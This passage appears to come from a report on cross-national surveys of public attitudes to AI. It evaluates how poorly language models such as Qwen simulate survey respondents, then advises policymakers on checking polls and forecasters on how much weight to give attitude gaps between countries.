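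The models ranked countries moderately well, almost entirely because they were given the country's name. When Qwen, the better model, was given only a person's sex, age and year of birth, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country raised it to 0.52, and the country's name alone did equally well. Further details such as education, income and politics brought no consistent improvement. The models predicted individuals' answers poorly. Within a country, the typical correlation between simulated and real answers was no more than 0.03, compared with 0.21 for an ordinary statistical prediction from five demographic facts.

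Response format caused problems for the models, as it does for people. When given a full description of each respondent, Qwen ranked the countries in roughly reverse order on 11 of the 42 questions. On ten of those, a higher number meant less of the thing asked about, and the prompt gave only a range of numbers without saying what the ends meant. Labeling the ends of the scale in words removed most of the reversals.

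The average of neighbouring countries predicted the level of a country's answers more accurately than Qwen did on 41 of 42 questions. Qwen's typical error was 18% of the scale, more than three times that of the neighbouring-country average. Qwen also made countries look far more alike than they are.

Newer and larger models may well do better on all of these measures. That would not solve the problem of differential bias, because the test of a simulation is whether it reproduces a survey. A model that learned from published polls that Indonesians are very excited about AI would repeat the figure along with any bias in it. Wang notes that when simulated averages match real ones, we cannot tell whether the model is drawing on knowledge of surveys, national stereotypes or local habits in using answer scales. Simulated respondents therefore provide no independent evidence for estimating σ_b,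 and a government with no survey of its own public would learn more from its neighbours' surveys than from a simulation.

### Advice for policymakers

An official can test a cited poll with a few questions, most of which the pollster's methodology note should answer.

- How did people get into the sample? Roser describes an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel and found 3%.
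- What exactly did the question say, in each language? If the pollster has not published the translations, allow the full 11 points for them.
- How many people chose a middle answer or had no opinion, and did the pollster leave them out?
- What did the same people say to the opposite statement?
- Could an honest answer have got anyone into trouble?
- Does another pollster, using another wording, find the same country ahead? If not, the ranking should stay out of the document.
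- Is the question about the decision in hand? Enthusiasm for AI products says little about facial recognition in railway stations.

Many decisions need no comparison with other countries. A health ministry choosing between AI for reading scans and AI for booking appointments needs to know which its own patients prefer. An energy regulator needs to know whether people near a proposed data centre object to it, a question Annenberg asked directly. A government introducing a labelling rule can ask similar samples the same question before and after. In each case the bias is either shared between the options or stable over time, so most of it cancels out.

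Comparisons between countries matter more to a body negotiating common rules, but even there it is more useful to know whether a majority in each country supports a given rule than how far apart the countries are. If a country's reported support is typically off by 8.5 points, a reported 60% means about a seven in eight chance that a majority really supports the rule, and at 75% a majority is almost certain.

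### Advice for forecasters

Suppose a forecaster thinks a typical country has a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) of passing a binding AI law within two years, and guesses that each additional 20 points of public concern multiplies the odds by 1.5. The table shows the forecast for a country whose public is more concerned than average.

| Reported extra concern | Forecast without a discount | Forecast with 73% kept |
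|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 23% | 22% |
| 50 points | 41% | 34% |

A 10-point gap barely changes the forecast, with or without the discount, so it is hardly worth looking up. A 50-point gap is worth including, but its effect depends even more on the guessed multiplier than on the discount. If 20 points of concern multiplied the odds by only 1.22, the discounted forecast would be 27%. The evidence from South Korea and the United States gives no reason to think the multiplier is large.

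Cross-country attitude data deserve little weight in a forecast, less than the base rate for similar countries, the government's announced plans and, for forecasts of adoption, current use and its recent growth. They deserve more weight when several surveys with different wordings agree, when the gap exceeds about 25 points, or when the forecast is about opinion itself. A forecast of the next wave of the same poll should not discount the gap at all, because that wave will repeat most of the same bias.
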